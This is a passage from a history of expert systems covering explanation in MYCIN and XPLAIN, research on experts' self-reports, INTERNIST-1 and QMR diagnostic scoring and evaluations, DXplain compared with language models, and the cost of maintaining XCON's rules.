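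NEOMYCIN left support largely alone. Clancey called it a bottomless pit and steered his physicians away from it. He did write a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating their conditions to steps in an infection. For alcoholism, it printed that organisms from the throat and mouth can get into the lungs and that the patient's defenses are weak. The reader still had to know that diplococcus normally lives in the mouth and throat and that blood can carry it from the lungs to the brain's lining.

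### Generating the rules from the reasons

*Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter in the MYCIN builders' history, cites a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a consultation program. William Swartout, a doctoral student at M.I.T., tried to meet this requirement by capturing the reasons behind the rules before anyone wrote the rules.

His test case was digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. A group from M.I.T. and Tufts had already built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which adjusted the dose to the patient. According to the introduction to a reprint of Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, it performed excellently, but it could only describe what it was doing, not justify it. The original paper explains that a programmer needs the justifying knowledge only while writing the program,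 so it never appears in the code. Builders could write explanations by hand, but they would have to revise them every time the code changed.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, had a program write the adviser instead. XPLAIN started from a goal, a set of facts about the field and a set of general principles. The facts included these:

```
digitalis        causes  increased automaticity
low potassium    causes  increased automaticity
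high calcium     causes  increased automaticity
increased automaticity   can cause  ventricular fibrillation
```

Automaticity is the tendency of heart cells to fire on their own, and ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. One of the principles, lightly paraphrased, was that if a finding and a drug both cause the same dangerous change, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

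XPLAIN searched the facts for combinations that fit the principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, wrote a step to reduce the dose for each, and recorded how it had derived each step. If a user asked why the adviser asked for the potassium level, the adviser could use this record to explain that low potassium increases automaticity, as digitalis does, so it would lower the dose. Because the code and the explanation came from the same derivation, XPLAIN could produce both a new step and the reason for it if somebody added a third finding with the same effect.

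This took a lot of extra work because someone had to state the physiology separately from the advice, find a principle general enough to cover several rules, and build the program that combined them. Swartout used the method on parts of one advisory program, in a field with well-understood mechanisms. In medicine, the mechanisms are often not well understood. Clancey describes the idea of a compromised host, on which many of MYCIN's rules depend, as a label for a poorly understood causal pattern. XPLAIN also could not justify the basic facts its explanations relied on, such as the fact that low potassium increases automaticity.

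### What people can report about their own judgment

XPLAIN also needed someone who could state the reasons. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that the justification clearly was not a step in their normal reasoning. Clancey's explanation is that doctors don't need to go through the causal steps because these stay the same from patient to patient. Some doctors may never have learned them.

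P. E. Johnson, who studied how physicians diagnose, argued more generally in *What Kind of Expert Should a System Be?* (1983) that people become less aware of what they know as they get better at a task. The knowledge that engineers most want is therefore often what experts are least able to describe. This is plausible, but it came from observing experts, and it does not show whether their explanations are incomplete or wrong.

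Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) collected evidence that people's explanations of their own choices can be wrong. In one study, 52 passersby chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

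In another study, students memorized pairs of words and later named a product in a given category. Students who had learned "ocean" with "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such sets, learning the related words raised the share of target answers from about 10 percent to 20 percent. The students mostly gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not observe the causes of their judgments and instead offer a plausible theory of what would cause them. In several of their comparisons, outsiders who only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had made the judgment.

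This is a problem for a knowledge engineer, because an expert's plausible theory would probably sound a lot like a good rule. But the evidence is indirect, because shoppers choosing among identical stockings, unlike doctors, had no good reasons to discover.

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) tested a skill that people learned in the laboratory, in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. In one of their tasks, people managed a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce each period, with the aim of keeping output at a target of 9,000 tons. They did not know the formula, which was

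output = 2 × workforce − previous output

with output in thousands of tons, workforce in hundreds, and a random error of up to one unit. Suppose output is 6. The obvious move is to set the workforce at 9 and keep it there, but (ignoring the error) output then goes to 12, back to 6, and to 12 again. To get 9, the manager has to set the workforce halfway between the target and the last output, which here means 7 or 8.

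Practice made people significantly better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Their control did improve when they received the instruction and also had to talk through their decisions as they worked. So explicit knowledge and control were not completely separate, since explicit knowledge could help once people had to apply it.

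The participants were beginners on an artificial task, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about a specialist with twenty years of practice. They show that someone can learn to do a thing well from experience without learning to describe it. They also show that a rule can exist even when the people doing the task cannot state it, because the sugar factory follows a rule one line long.

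### The Dreyfus argument

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that the problem goes deeper than poor memory or poor self-observation. In outline, their argument is this:

1. Beginners follow rules that anyone can apply without experience. For example, a learner driver shifts into second gear at a certain speed.
2. With practice they start to notice things that nobody has defined for them, such as the sound of an engine that is working too hard, and to recognize whole situations as similar to earlier ones.
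3. Experts see what to do in a familiar situation without working it out. They are not following rules, even unconsciously.
4. When a knowledge engineer asks for rules, experts therefore go back to the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use.
5. A program that applies those rules can become competent, but it won't reach the level of the experts.

The third step is the crux. As evidence, the Dreyfuses had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own. This is fairly good evidence that strong players don't need much conscious analysis to find good moves. It is weaker evidence that they use no rules, because a brain could apply rules without the person knowing. Clancey thought something like this was true of doctors. He treated their direct associations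 between symptoms and diseases as reasoning with the unnecessary steps left out.

Even if the Dreyfuses are right about the brain, the fifth step doesn't follow. A program can reach an expert's verdicts without working the way the expert does, and the one-line rule for the sugar factory would beat most practiced managers. A program only needs rules that are good enough, and whether someone can find them depends on the field. The fourth step is also weak. If experts could only repeat what they had learned as students, PUFF's engineers would not have got 55 rules that were in no textbook.

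MYCIN's results on meningitis also count against the conclusion. The Dreyfuses can partly answer this, because MYCIN worked from written summaries, and they hold that a large part of expertise is noticing what matters in the first place.

### Thinking aloud and working from cases

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more practical reply to the pessimists in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report the information that passes through their short-term memory during a task, either by thinking aloud or by recalling it immediately afterwards. Thinking aloud in this way may slow them down but does not otherwise change how they do the task. Reports become unreliable when a researcher asks about something the person never attended to, asks long afterwards, or asks for general reasons, because people then have to infer an answer.

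This explains the stocking result. The shoppers had probably not attended to position, and the interviewer asked them to explain a choice instead of recording their thoughts while they made it. The account also fits Johnson's claim, because practice makes the intermediate steps of a skill automatic, and people cannot report steps they never attend to. An expert thinking aloud may therefore report less than a student.

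Ericsson and Simon's account supports what the better knowledge engineers were already doing. They asked experts to judge particular patients, and turned to general rules only when a verdict was wrong. Beckett's most useful remarks also came while he was watching a student work on a case. But many builders did not work this way. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of elicitation methods, said that builders often tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. It found that no method was best everywhere, and advised choosing one to suit the field, the task, the expert and the engineer.

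Working from cases reveals the rule much better than the reason for it. A doctor who avoids tetracycline for a four-year-old is probably not thinking about chelation, so a transcript of the doctor's thoughts won't mention it. The doctor may answer if asked why, but Ericsson and Simon expect people to answer such questions by inference. The engineer then has to check that inference against pharmacology, as a separate claim from the rule.

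A rule can be useful even when the reason given for it is wrong. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful, and Clancey says the explanation still helps students remember it.

Clancey had once thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he thought people could construct any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances changed, and that the useful thing to record was what had been wrong with the previous version when people used it. Such a record might have explained why his own papers give different age limits for tetracycline, 8 in one and 7 in two others.

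## Covering internal medicine by hand: INTERNIST-1 and its successors, 1971–2025

MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection, and PUFF interpreted breathing tests. In the early 1970s a group at the University of Pittsburgh set out to cover all of internal medicine, the branch that treats adults' diseases mostly without surgery. Their program, INTERNIST-1, worked from a patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results, and could diagnose more than one disease in the same patient.

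The group's expert was Jack Myers, who had just stepped down after fifteen years as Pittsburgh's chairman of medicine. He had a photographic memory and spent 20 hours a week in the library, and other leading clinicians brought him their most puzzling cases. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, studied how Myers reasoned by having him think aloud over such cases, a method Herbert Simon had developed. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973, recounts in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that Myers and Pople were then abandoning their first program. It reasoned from the causes of disease, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. It also looked for a single explanation for all the findings, so it never settled on an answer when a patient had two unrelated diseases.

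The Pittsburgh group started with the kind of causal knowledge that Clancey found missing from MYCIN, but gave it up because their program could not search it efficiently. At Myers's suggestion, they turned to the simpler method of listing the findings that occur in each disease and comparing the lists with the patient's findings.

### How INTERNIST-1 stored a disease

Most of the knowledge base consisted of disease profiles. A profile lists the symptoms, physical signs, laboratory results and background facts that doctors have reported in patients with the disease, and gives each finding two numbers:

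- The *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a doctor suspect this disease. A 0 means that the finding is too common to suggest anything, and a 5 means that it occurs only in this disease.
- The *frequency*, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 1 means rarely, and a 5 means in essentially every case.

Each finding has a third number, its *import*, which is the same for every disease. It ranges from 1, for a finding doctors can easily disregard, to 5, for one the final diagnosis must explain.

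A finding's evoking strength and frequency can differ a lot. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, which is liver inflammation caused by drinking, fever has a frequency of 4 because most patients have it, but an evoking strength of 0 because so many other diseases also cause fever.

In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) describe the numbers as shorthand for judgments, because in most cases the medical literature contained no true figures. The program converted these numbers to points as follows.

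| Number on the scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | +1 | +4 | +10 | +20 | +40 | +80 |
| Finding in the profile but absent (frequency) | | −1 | −4 | −7 | −15 | −30 |
| Finding present but not in the profile (import) | | −2 | −6 | −10 | −20 | −40 |

Take a made-up patient with a long history of alcoholism, jaundice, a fever, a moderately raised liver enzyme in the blood, an enlarged spleen, and spider angiomata (small clusters of dilated blood vessels in the skin). The patient's appetite is normal. With the numbers from INTERNIST-1's own profile, and an assumed import of 3 for the spleen, alcoholic hepatitis scores 10:

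| Finding | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Spider angiomata | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Raised liver enzyme | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Loss of appetite, absent | frequency 4 | −15 |
| Enlarged spleen, not in the profile | import 3 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

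A disease's total score mattered only in comparison with the scores of competing diseases. INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. If together they explained more, the patient might have both. This rule let the program sort hundreds of possible diseases into separate problems without a fixed classification, which the group had tried and found too rigid for diseases such as infectious mononucleosis, an infection of both the liver and the lymph nodes.

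Suppose the nearest competitor scores −20, so alcoholic hepatitis is 30 points ahead. The program accepted a diagnosis only if it led by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in just one disease. When the lead was this small and there were only a few competitors, it asked questions that would separate them. A liver biopsy might show neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, around the small vessels that enter the liver. This finding has an evoking strength of 3 and a frequency of 5 in alcoholic hepatitis, so it adds 20 points if present and subtracts 30 if absent. If it is present, the competitor also loses 20 points, provided the finding has an import of 4 and is not in the competitor's profile. The lead then grows to 70, and the program looks for findings specific to alcoholic hepatitis that might raise it to at least 90.

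After accepting a diagnosis, the program set aside every finding that the diagnosis explained and started again with the rest. It also gave bonus points to diseases related to the one it had accepted. For example, accepting alcoholic hepatitis added 40 points to the score for acute pancreatitis, which the profile of alcoholic hepatitis lists as sometimes occurring with it. The program could not withdraw a diagnosis it had accepted, even if later findings contradicted it.

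### The labor of a profile

To keep the knowledge base from depending on an expert's memory, even his own, Myers allowed a finding into a profile only if two separate groups of doctors had seen it in their own patients and published it. The frequencies also came from the literature. The evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians, probably because articles on a disease report how often its patients have a symptom, but seldom how often people with the symptom have the disease.

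Medical students, residents and faculty members volunteered to write the profiles. A volunteer began with textbooks, read between 50 and 250 journal articles, and took unresolved points to specialists. Miller says the reading typically took two to four weeks of full-time work. The volunteer then had a list of about 85 findings on average, which Myers and the group reviewed in a seminar. Myers tested the new profile on a textbook case of the disease and on harder published ones. If the program missed a diagnosis, he looked for the gap that caused the mistake, but he changed the profile only if published evidence supported the change. MYCIN's builders, by contrast, changed rules until the expert accepted the result.

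By 1982 the knowledge base had more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. Miller and colleagues estimated that the work had taken 15 person-years and that the profiles covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Fifteen person-years is about a week and a half per disease, less than Miller said the reading alone usually took, so the figure may leave out some of the volunteers' time. By 2010 the total labor, including upkeep, was about 50 person-years.

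Upkeep was moderate because the profiles described the findings that untreated diseases cause, which change slowly, whereas the best treatment for a disease may change within a few years. Miller estimates that 1 to 3 percent of a typical profile's findings changed each year. The group still did some maintenance almost every day and reviewed the literature on each disease again every five to ten years.

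The method also gave very similar results when different experts used it. Nunzia Giuse led a study in the early 1990s in which clinical experts at seven distant sites each wrote a profile of the same disease, an abscess near the kidney, using the same 109 articles and a program that enforced the group's conventions. The similarity of their profiles is good evidence that experts can summarize published findings consistently, but weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody had published, because they all worked from the same articles.

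### Nineteen cases from Boston

For the 1982 evaluation, Miller and colleagues used cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. Each came from an exercise in which an invited expert, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues before a pathologist reveals the answer. INTERNIST-1 received only the findings the discussant had been given.

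The group read the final diagnoses of 42 cases and rejected every case with a major disease that had no profile, because the program could not diagnose such a disease. The remaining 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

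A tentative diagnosis counted as correct only if the right disease was at the top of the list. The program identified slightly fewer of the patients' diseases than the hospital's doctors did and clearly fewer than the discussants, though it also named slightly fewer diseases that the patients did not have. Because the discussants were experts speaking in public, this was a strong result for a scoring scheme that its builders called simple and ad hoc. They still concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

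The sample was small, and the group had read the final diagnoses before anyone entered the cases. Translating a case report into the program's 3,550 terms takes judgment, and someone who knows the diagnosis may favor terms that fit it.

The selection of cases also hides how much the gaps in the knowledge base would matter in practice. The 19 cases averaged 2.3 major diagnoses each. If the knowledge base contained 70 percent of major diagnoses and the gaps fell at random, it would contain every diagnosis in such a case about 0.7^2.3 = 44 percent of the time, close to the 19 out of 42 (45 percent) that the group found. A knowledge base that covers 70 percent of diseases can therefore fully cover fewer than half of difficult patients, because such patients often have more than one disease.

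### What the profiles left out

INTERNIST-1's most frequent failure in the test was attributing a finding to the wrong cause, which it did six times. Its disease profiles mixed the effects of a disease with factors that make the disease more likely, and a finding's evoking strength and frequency did not indicate which it was. In one case the program accepted a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain due to liver failure, and treated it as the explanation for the patient's low potassium. Low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause.

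The program had no representation of anatomy either. In one patient, a mass was compressing the stomach, and the program could not tell whether the mass was in the pancreas or the liver. It diagnosed liver cancer, but the patient had pancreatitis.

The program also represented time poorly, because it received all the findings as one unordered list. Miller's example is appendicitis, which typically starts with pain around the navel that moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, may have lower right pain and fever for a long time before pain develops around the navel. The program would receive the same findings for both patients, apart from one term that marked the pain as acute or chronic. It represented severity poorly too, which contributed to two of the failures.

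Like MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 counted overlapping evidence twice. People with high levels of conjugated bilirubin, a bile pigment, in their blood usually have it in their urine too, but the program gave points for both findings. This favored whichever disease was the most common explanation.

Pople worked on a successor called CADUCEUS, whose profiles would describe a disease through intermediate states of the body, such as abnormal handling of bilirubin. These states would connect causes to findings, and a disease could explain a finding only if the state that produces it was present. But someone had to write the new profiles, and medical articles rarely described the time course or severity of a disease in a consistent way. Myers said he had already put a person-decade into INTERNIST-1 and did not have another "person-century" left. Much of what CADUCEUS needed had never been systematically recorded,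 so the problem was no longer only that experts could not state their knowledge.

### Counted numbers and judged numbers

INTERNIST-1's evoking strengths were judgments, and an incorrect number in a profile was one of the faults the 1982 test exposed. An alternative was to count patients. F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds, in England, did this for sudden abdominal pain. Their program used Bayes' theorem, which combines how common each disease is with how often its patients have each finding:

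P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

Suppose the only possible diagnoses are appendicitis and pain with no identifiable cause, and that 85 patients have the first for every 149 with the second. The odds of appendicitis start at 0.57 to 1. If 70 percent of patients with appendicitis have a certain sign but only 20 percent of the others do (invented figures), finding it multiplies the odds by 3.5, to about 2 to 1. Multiplying for several findings assumes that they are independent within each disease, so this method can also double-count evidence when they are not.

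In 1971 the Leeds group tested the program on 304 patients who came to one surgical unit with pain that had started within the past week. The program used the findings that a mid-level surgeon had recorded on first seeing the patient, and the surgical team did not see its results. The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 279 cases, or 91.8 percent. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 cases, or 79.6 percent, even though that clinician often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior clinicians recognized 75. The program wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 6 patients whose pain had no serious cause, while the senior clinicians did so in 27.

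This is far better than INTERNIST-1's result, but on a much easier problem. The program here chose among seven categories, including pain with no specific cause. Eight patients had conditions outside those categories, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a ruptured spleen, which the program could not have identified. The group classed these as failures, along with two patients whose findings the clinicians could not agree on. Nobody could have collected such counts for 500 diseases and 3,550 findings, many of them rare.

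The Leeds group then tested its program with probabilities supplied by clinicians. In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) ran the program twice on the same 472 new patients, once using the records of 600 earlier patients and once using probabilities estimated by six clinicians. The program was less accurate with the estimates. Since the patients were the same, the loss came from the numbers, and the clinicians evidently could not say accurately how often each disease produces each symptom.

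Certainty factors and evoking strengths require a similar judgment from the expert. The Leeds result is a reason to distrust such numbers, even when the expert has correctly named the findings that matter. But it doesn't show how much accuracy INTERNIST-1 lost by relying on them. Myers was an exceptional diagnostician, his scale had only six steps, and he could compare the value for one disease with the values he had already given to others that cause the same finding.

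### From oracle to assistant

INTERNIST-1 was also slow to use. A doctor needed 60 to 90 minutes to translate a case into the program's terms, enter it, and wait for the program to work through it. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run it directly. More fundamentally, its builders came to see that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, so few need a program that takes over the whole job.

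Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that diagnostic expert systems were poorly accepted partly because they followed the "Greek oracle" model, in which the doctor hands over the facts of the case and receives an answer. Miller and Fred Masarie had already built a replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer. It used the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base but left the doctor in charge of the diagnosis.

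QMR took seconds or minutes to use, and doctors could use it in several ways. It could serve as a reference book, to look up the most common findings in a disease or the diseases that most resemble gout. Given a few findings, it listed the diseases that might explain them. For fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, it listed 135, with a bacterial infection of the heart valves at the top. A doctor who already had a diagnosis in mind could enter it and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and which findings not yet entered were worth checking.

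The last of these uses requires less of the written knowledge. A program used as an oracle needs complete disease profiles and a sound way of weighing them, because the doctor sees only the result. A doctor who is checking an idea can ignore a bad suggestion and may still benefit from being reminded of one forgotten finding, so an error in a profile is less dangerous as long as the doctor is competent to notice it.

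Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested QMR and three other commercial programs, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each. The programs suggested the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of the cases. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of a program's suggestions were relevant, and every program left out more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant.

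Kassirer (1994) gave the field a C in the journal's accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. Still, the extra diagnoses are fairly good evidence for Miller and Masarie's position, because even experts would have found them useful. Berner and colleagues similarly recommended the programs for physicians who can pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the others. Novices, who have the most to gain from advice, are the least able to do this.

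In 1990 Masarie started a company to sell QMR, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation bought the company soon afterwards. The builders had found that even very capable doctors could not use the program productively after a one-hour lecture and demonstration, and that these doctors needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers did not get this training. By 2010 the program was no longer on sale.

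### DXplain against language models

DXplain, which the Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, is still in use. It has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings, and clinicians enter cases in its own vocabulary. By the 2020s it had a new kind of competitor in language models, which accept a case as ordinary text and have no hand-written profiles.

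In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 75 consecutive cases from the series used to test INTERNIST-1 in 1982. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 22 percent of cases and in its top three in 42 percent. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 20 and 24 percent. The cases and their answers are published, so the models may have been trained on them.

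Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, avoided this problem by using 36 difficult cases that, as far as they could tell, had never been published. They compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5, using the versions available in March 2024. Each system produced 25 ranked diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the correct one was among them. The language models received the text of each case. For DXplain, three physicians marked the clinical findings in each case, and two researchers who did not know the diagnoses translated the findings that at least two physicians had marked.

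| Correct diagnosis, of 36 cases | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the top 25, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Anywhere in the top 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the top 5, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain's figures here are for the version that received all the findings. It did better on most measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and 36 cases are too few to detect a modest one. Some of the researchers develop DXplain. DXplain also benefited from several physicians' reading of each case, although the team reports early signs that a language model could reliably translate the cases for it. Feldman and colleagues expected their results to change as language models improved, and the two models they tested are now more than two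 years old.

The 36 cases came from an earlier study of the question that Miller and Masarie had raised, whether doctors do better with a program than without one. Medical students, residents and senior physicians worked on the cases and then consulted one of two diagnostic programs. Their lists of possible diagnoses improved, the students' most of all. This partly addresses the worry about novices, at least for programs that list their suggestions so that users can compare them with their own.

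DXplain and the language models often failed on different cases. Given all findings and laboratory results, DXplain missed 10 diagnoses. It missed 9 of them in all four versions of the input, and at least one of the language models listed 6 of those 9. DXplain listed 7 of the 12 diagnoses that ChatGPT-4 missed and 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed.

DXplain had a profile for each of the 36 diseases, so none of its misses came from a missing profile. It missed some rare diseases because the patients had only vague findings, such as fever and anemia, and the program ranks common diseases first when the evidence is weak. In one case the profile lacked a relevant antibody finding. In another, a patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta had had chest pain for three weeks, and the profile counted such a long history too heavily against that diagnosis. A developer can find that weight in the profile,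 compare it with published cases and change it. Feldman and colleagues had no comparable way to find out why ChatGPT-4 or Gemini had missed a diagnosis.

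## The labor of upkeep and rare cases: XCON and thyroid reports, 1980–2011

A developer can quickly correct a wrong weight in one of DXplain's profiles, but upkeep takes a lot of work because there are many such faults and someone has to notice each one. One of the fullest records of this work comes from Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer whose expert system checked orders for machines.

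Digital let customers choose from a long list of options, so most orders were one of a kind. Technical editors in its assembly plants worked out how the parts of each order would fit together and drew diagrams for the technicians. A typical VAX-11 system had about 90 components. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this job. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, describes how he took on the problem in December 1978. He called his program R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

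### How R1 configured an order

MYCIN mostly worked backward from a goal, but R1 worked forward from the customer's order. A working memory held descriptions of the parts and of whatever R1 had assembled so far. On each cycle the inference engine found the rules whose conditions matched the working memory, applied one of them, and so changed the working memory for the next cycle. McDermott grouped the rules by subtask. This one, shortened from eight conditions to four, belongs to the subtask of plugging modules into backplanes, which are boards with rows of slots:

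```
IF    the current subtask is putting modules in backplanes, and
      the next module connects terminals to the computer, and
      it has no panel space yet, and
      a backplane of the right type has enough free slots
THEN  start checking for panel space
```

When two rules matched and one used all the data the other did and more, R1 applied the more specific one. A separate rule could therefore handle a special case while the ordinary rule stayed unchanged.

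McDermott had expected R1 to try an arrangement, test it, and undo it if it failed. Instead, R1 had enough knowledge at each step to choose the right component, so it could build the whole configuration without going back, even though a typical order took about 1,000 steps with an average of three possible paths at each.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

An engineer at Digital had already divided the job into subtasks. McDermott used the engineer's explanations and two manuals to build a prototype with 250 rules, which took about three person-months and configured simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because the experts kept finding special situations when they looked at its output. Discussing one mistake usually produced several rules, most of them about related situations that the mistake reminded the expert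 of.

The experts were poor judges of whether they had told McDermott everything relevant. For two subtasks they swore they had, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules. They were wrong, and he later had to replace the procedures with rules.

In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten involved finer details than the human editors normally worked out. Digital began using R1 in January 1980 and expected that it would soon configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly. From May to December, however, the plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders, which disturbed many people at the company.

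R1's error rate in the test had in fact been about the same as its later one. The reports fell about equally into five classes: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an error in the order data, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. Only the first three are faults in R1's knowledge, so about 24 percent of orders had such a fault. The test's 12 mistakes in 50 orders also give 24 percent, if no order had two. McDermott attributed the disappointing results to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

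Its rule base then grew for years.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | special situations added |
| June 1980 | 500 | rewritten in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | 850 | in use at all Digital's U.S. assembly plants |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | more computer models |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | all the computers Digital sold in large numbers |
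| 1987 | 6,200 | a successor under construction |

The figures up to 1980 are McDermott's. Those for 1982 and 1983 come from a 1984 account by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital, as summarized in KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*. By late 1983 the program also depended on 5,500 component descriptions, up from 420 in 1979. The 1987 count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

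The number of rules dropped in 1980 because of a rewrite that removed some 300 and added 50. Four people spent about four person-months in total on it. About half of the removed rules were redundant, or were special cases that one general rule could cover. McDermott thought that builders had to add knowledge piece by piece, because experts supply it only when they see a mistake. But he found that this leaves a tangled rule base that is hard to understand, and he expected to need at least one more rewrite.

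Rare orders account for only part of the growth. Bobrow and colleagues sorted 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. Somewhat under 40 percent refined the program's knowledge in major ways and 10 percent in minor ways. About 35 percent handled new types of computer, and 15 percent added tasks such as laying out cables and planning where the cabinets would stand.

Some additions to R1 were necessary because nobody had described the job correctly. One of R1's main purposes was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about 20 percent of all orders. In July 1980 a plant manager complained about this feature. When his plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered was useless to the technicians. R1 then had to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once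 without the parts that depended on them, which took about 50 more rules. The 1979 test could not have exposed this problem because the experts were checking whether the configurations were correct, and the problem was not an error in the configurations.

### What the upkeep cost

By 1987 about half of XCON's rules were changing every year, according to Soloway and colleagues. That is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, so Digital had designed a new rule language, RIME, and was using it to write a successor.

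The group that took charge of the program in 1980 was to have 12 people in its first year: a manager, five people for the rules, three for the component data, and three to fit the program into the company's other work. The rule writers needed about three months to become proficient in the language. Stephen Polit, a Digital employee, reports in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon, to take over maintenance. Digital later set up a training program for people who would support its expert systems, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

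XCON's labor figures support him. McDermott needed a little less than one person-year to get R1 ready to start replacing human editors. Turning it into the product of the mid-1980s, with about 3,500 rules, took more than 50 person-years, according to Bobrow and colleagues. So the first usable version took about 2 percent of the labor. The later work added only about 55 rules per person-year, compared with more than 750 in the first year. Much of the later labor must have gone into revising old rules, testing, and collecting data on components, so late rules were not necessarily 14 times harder to write.

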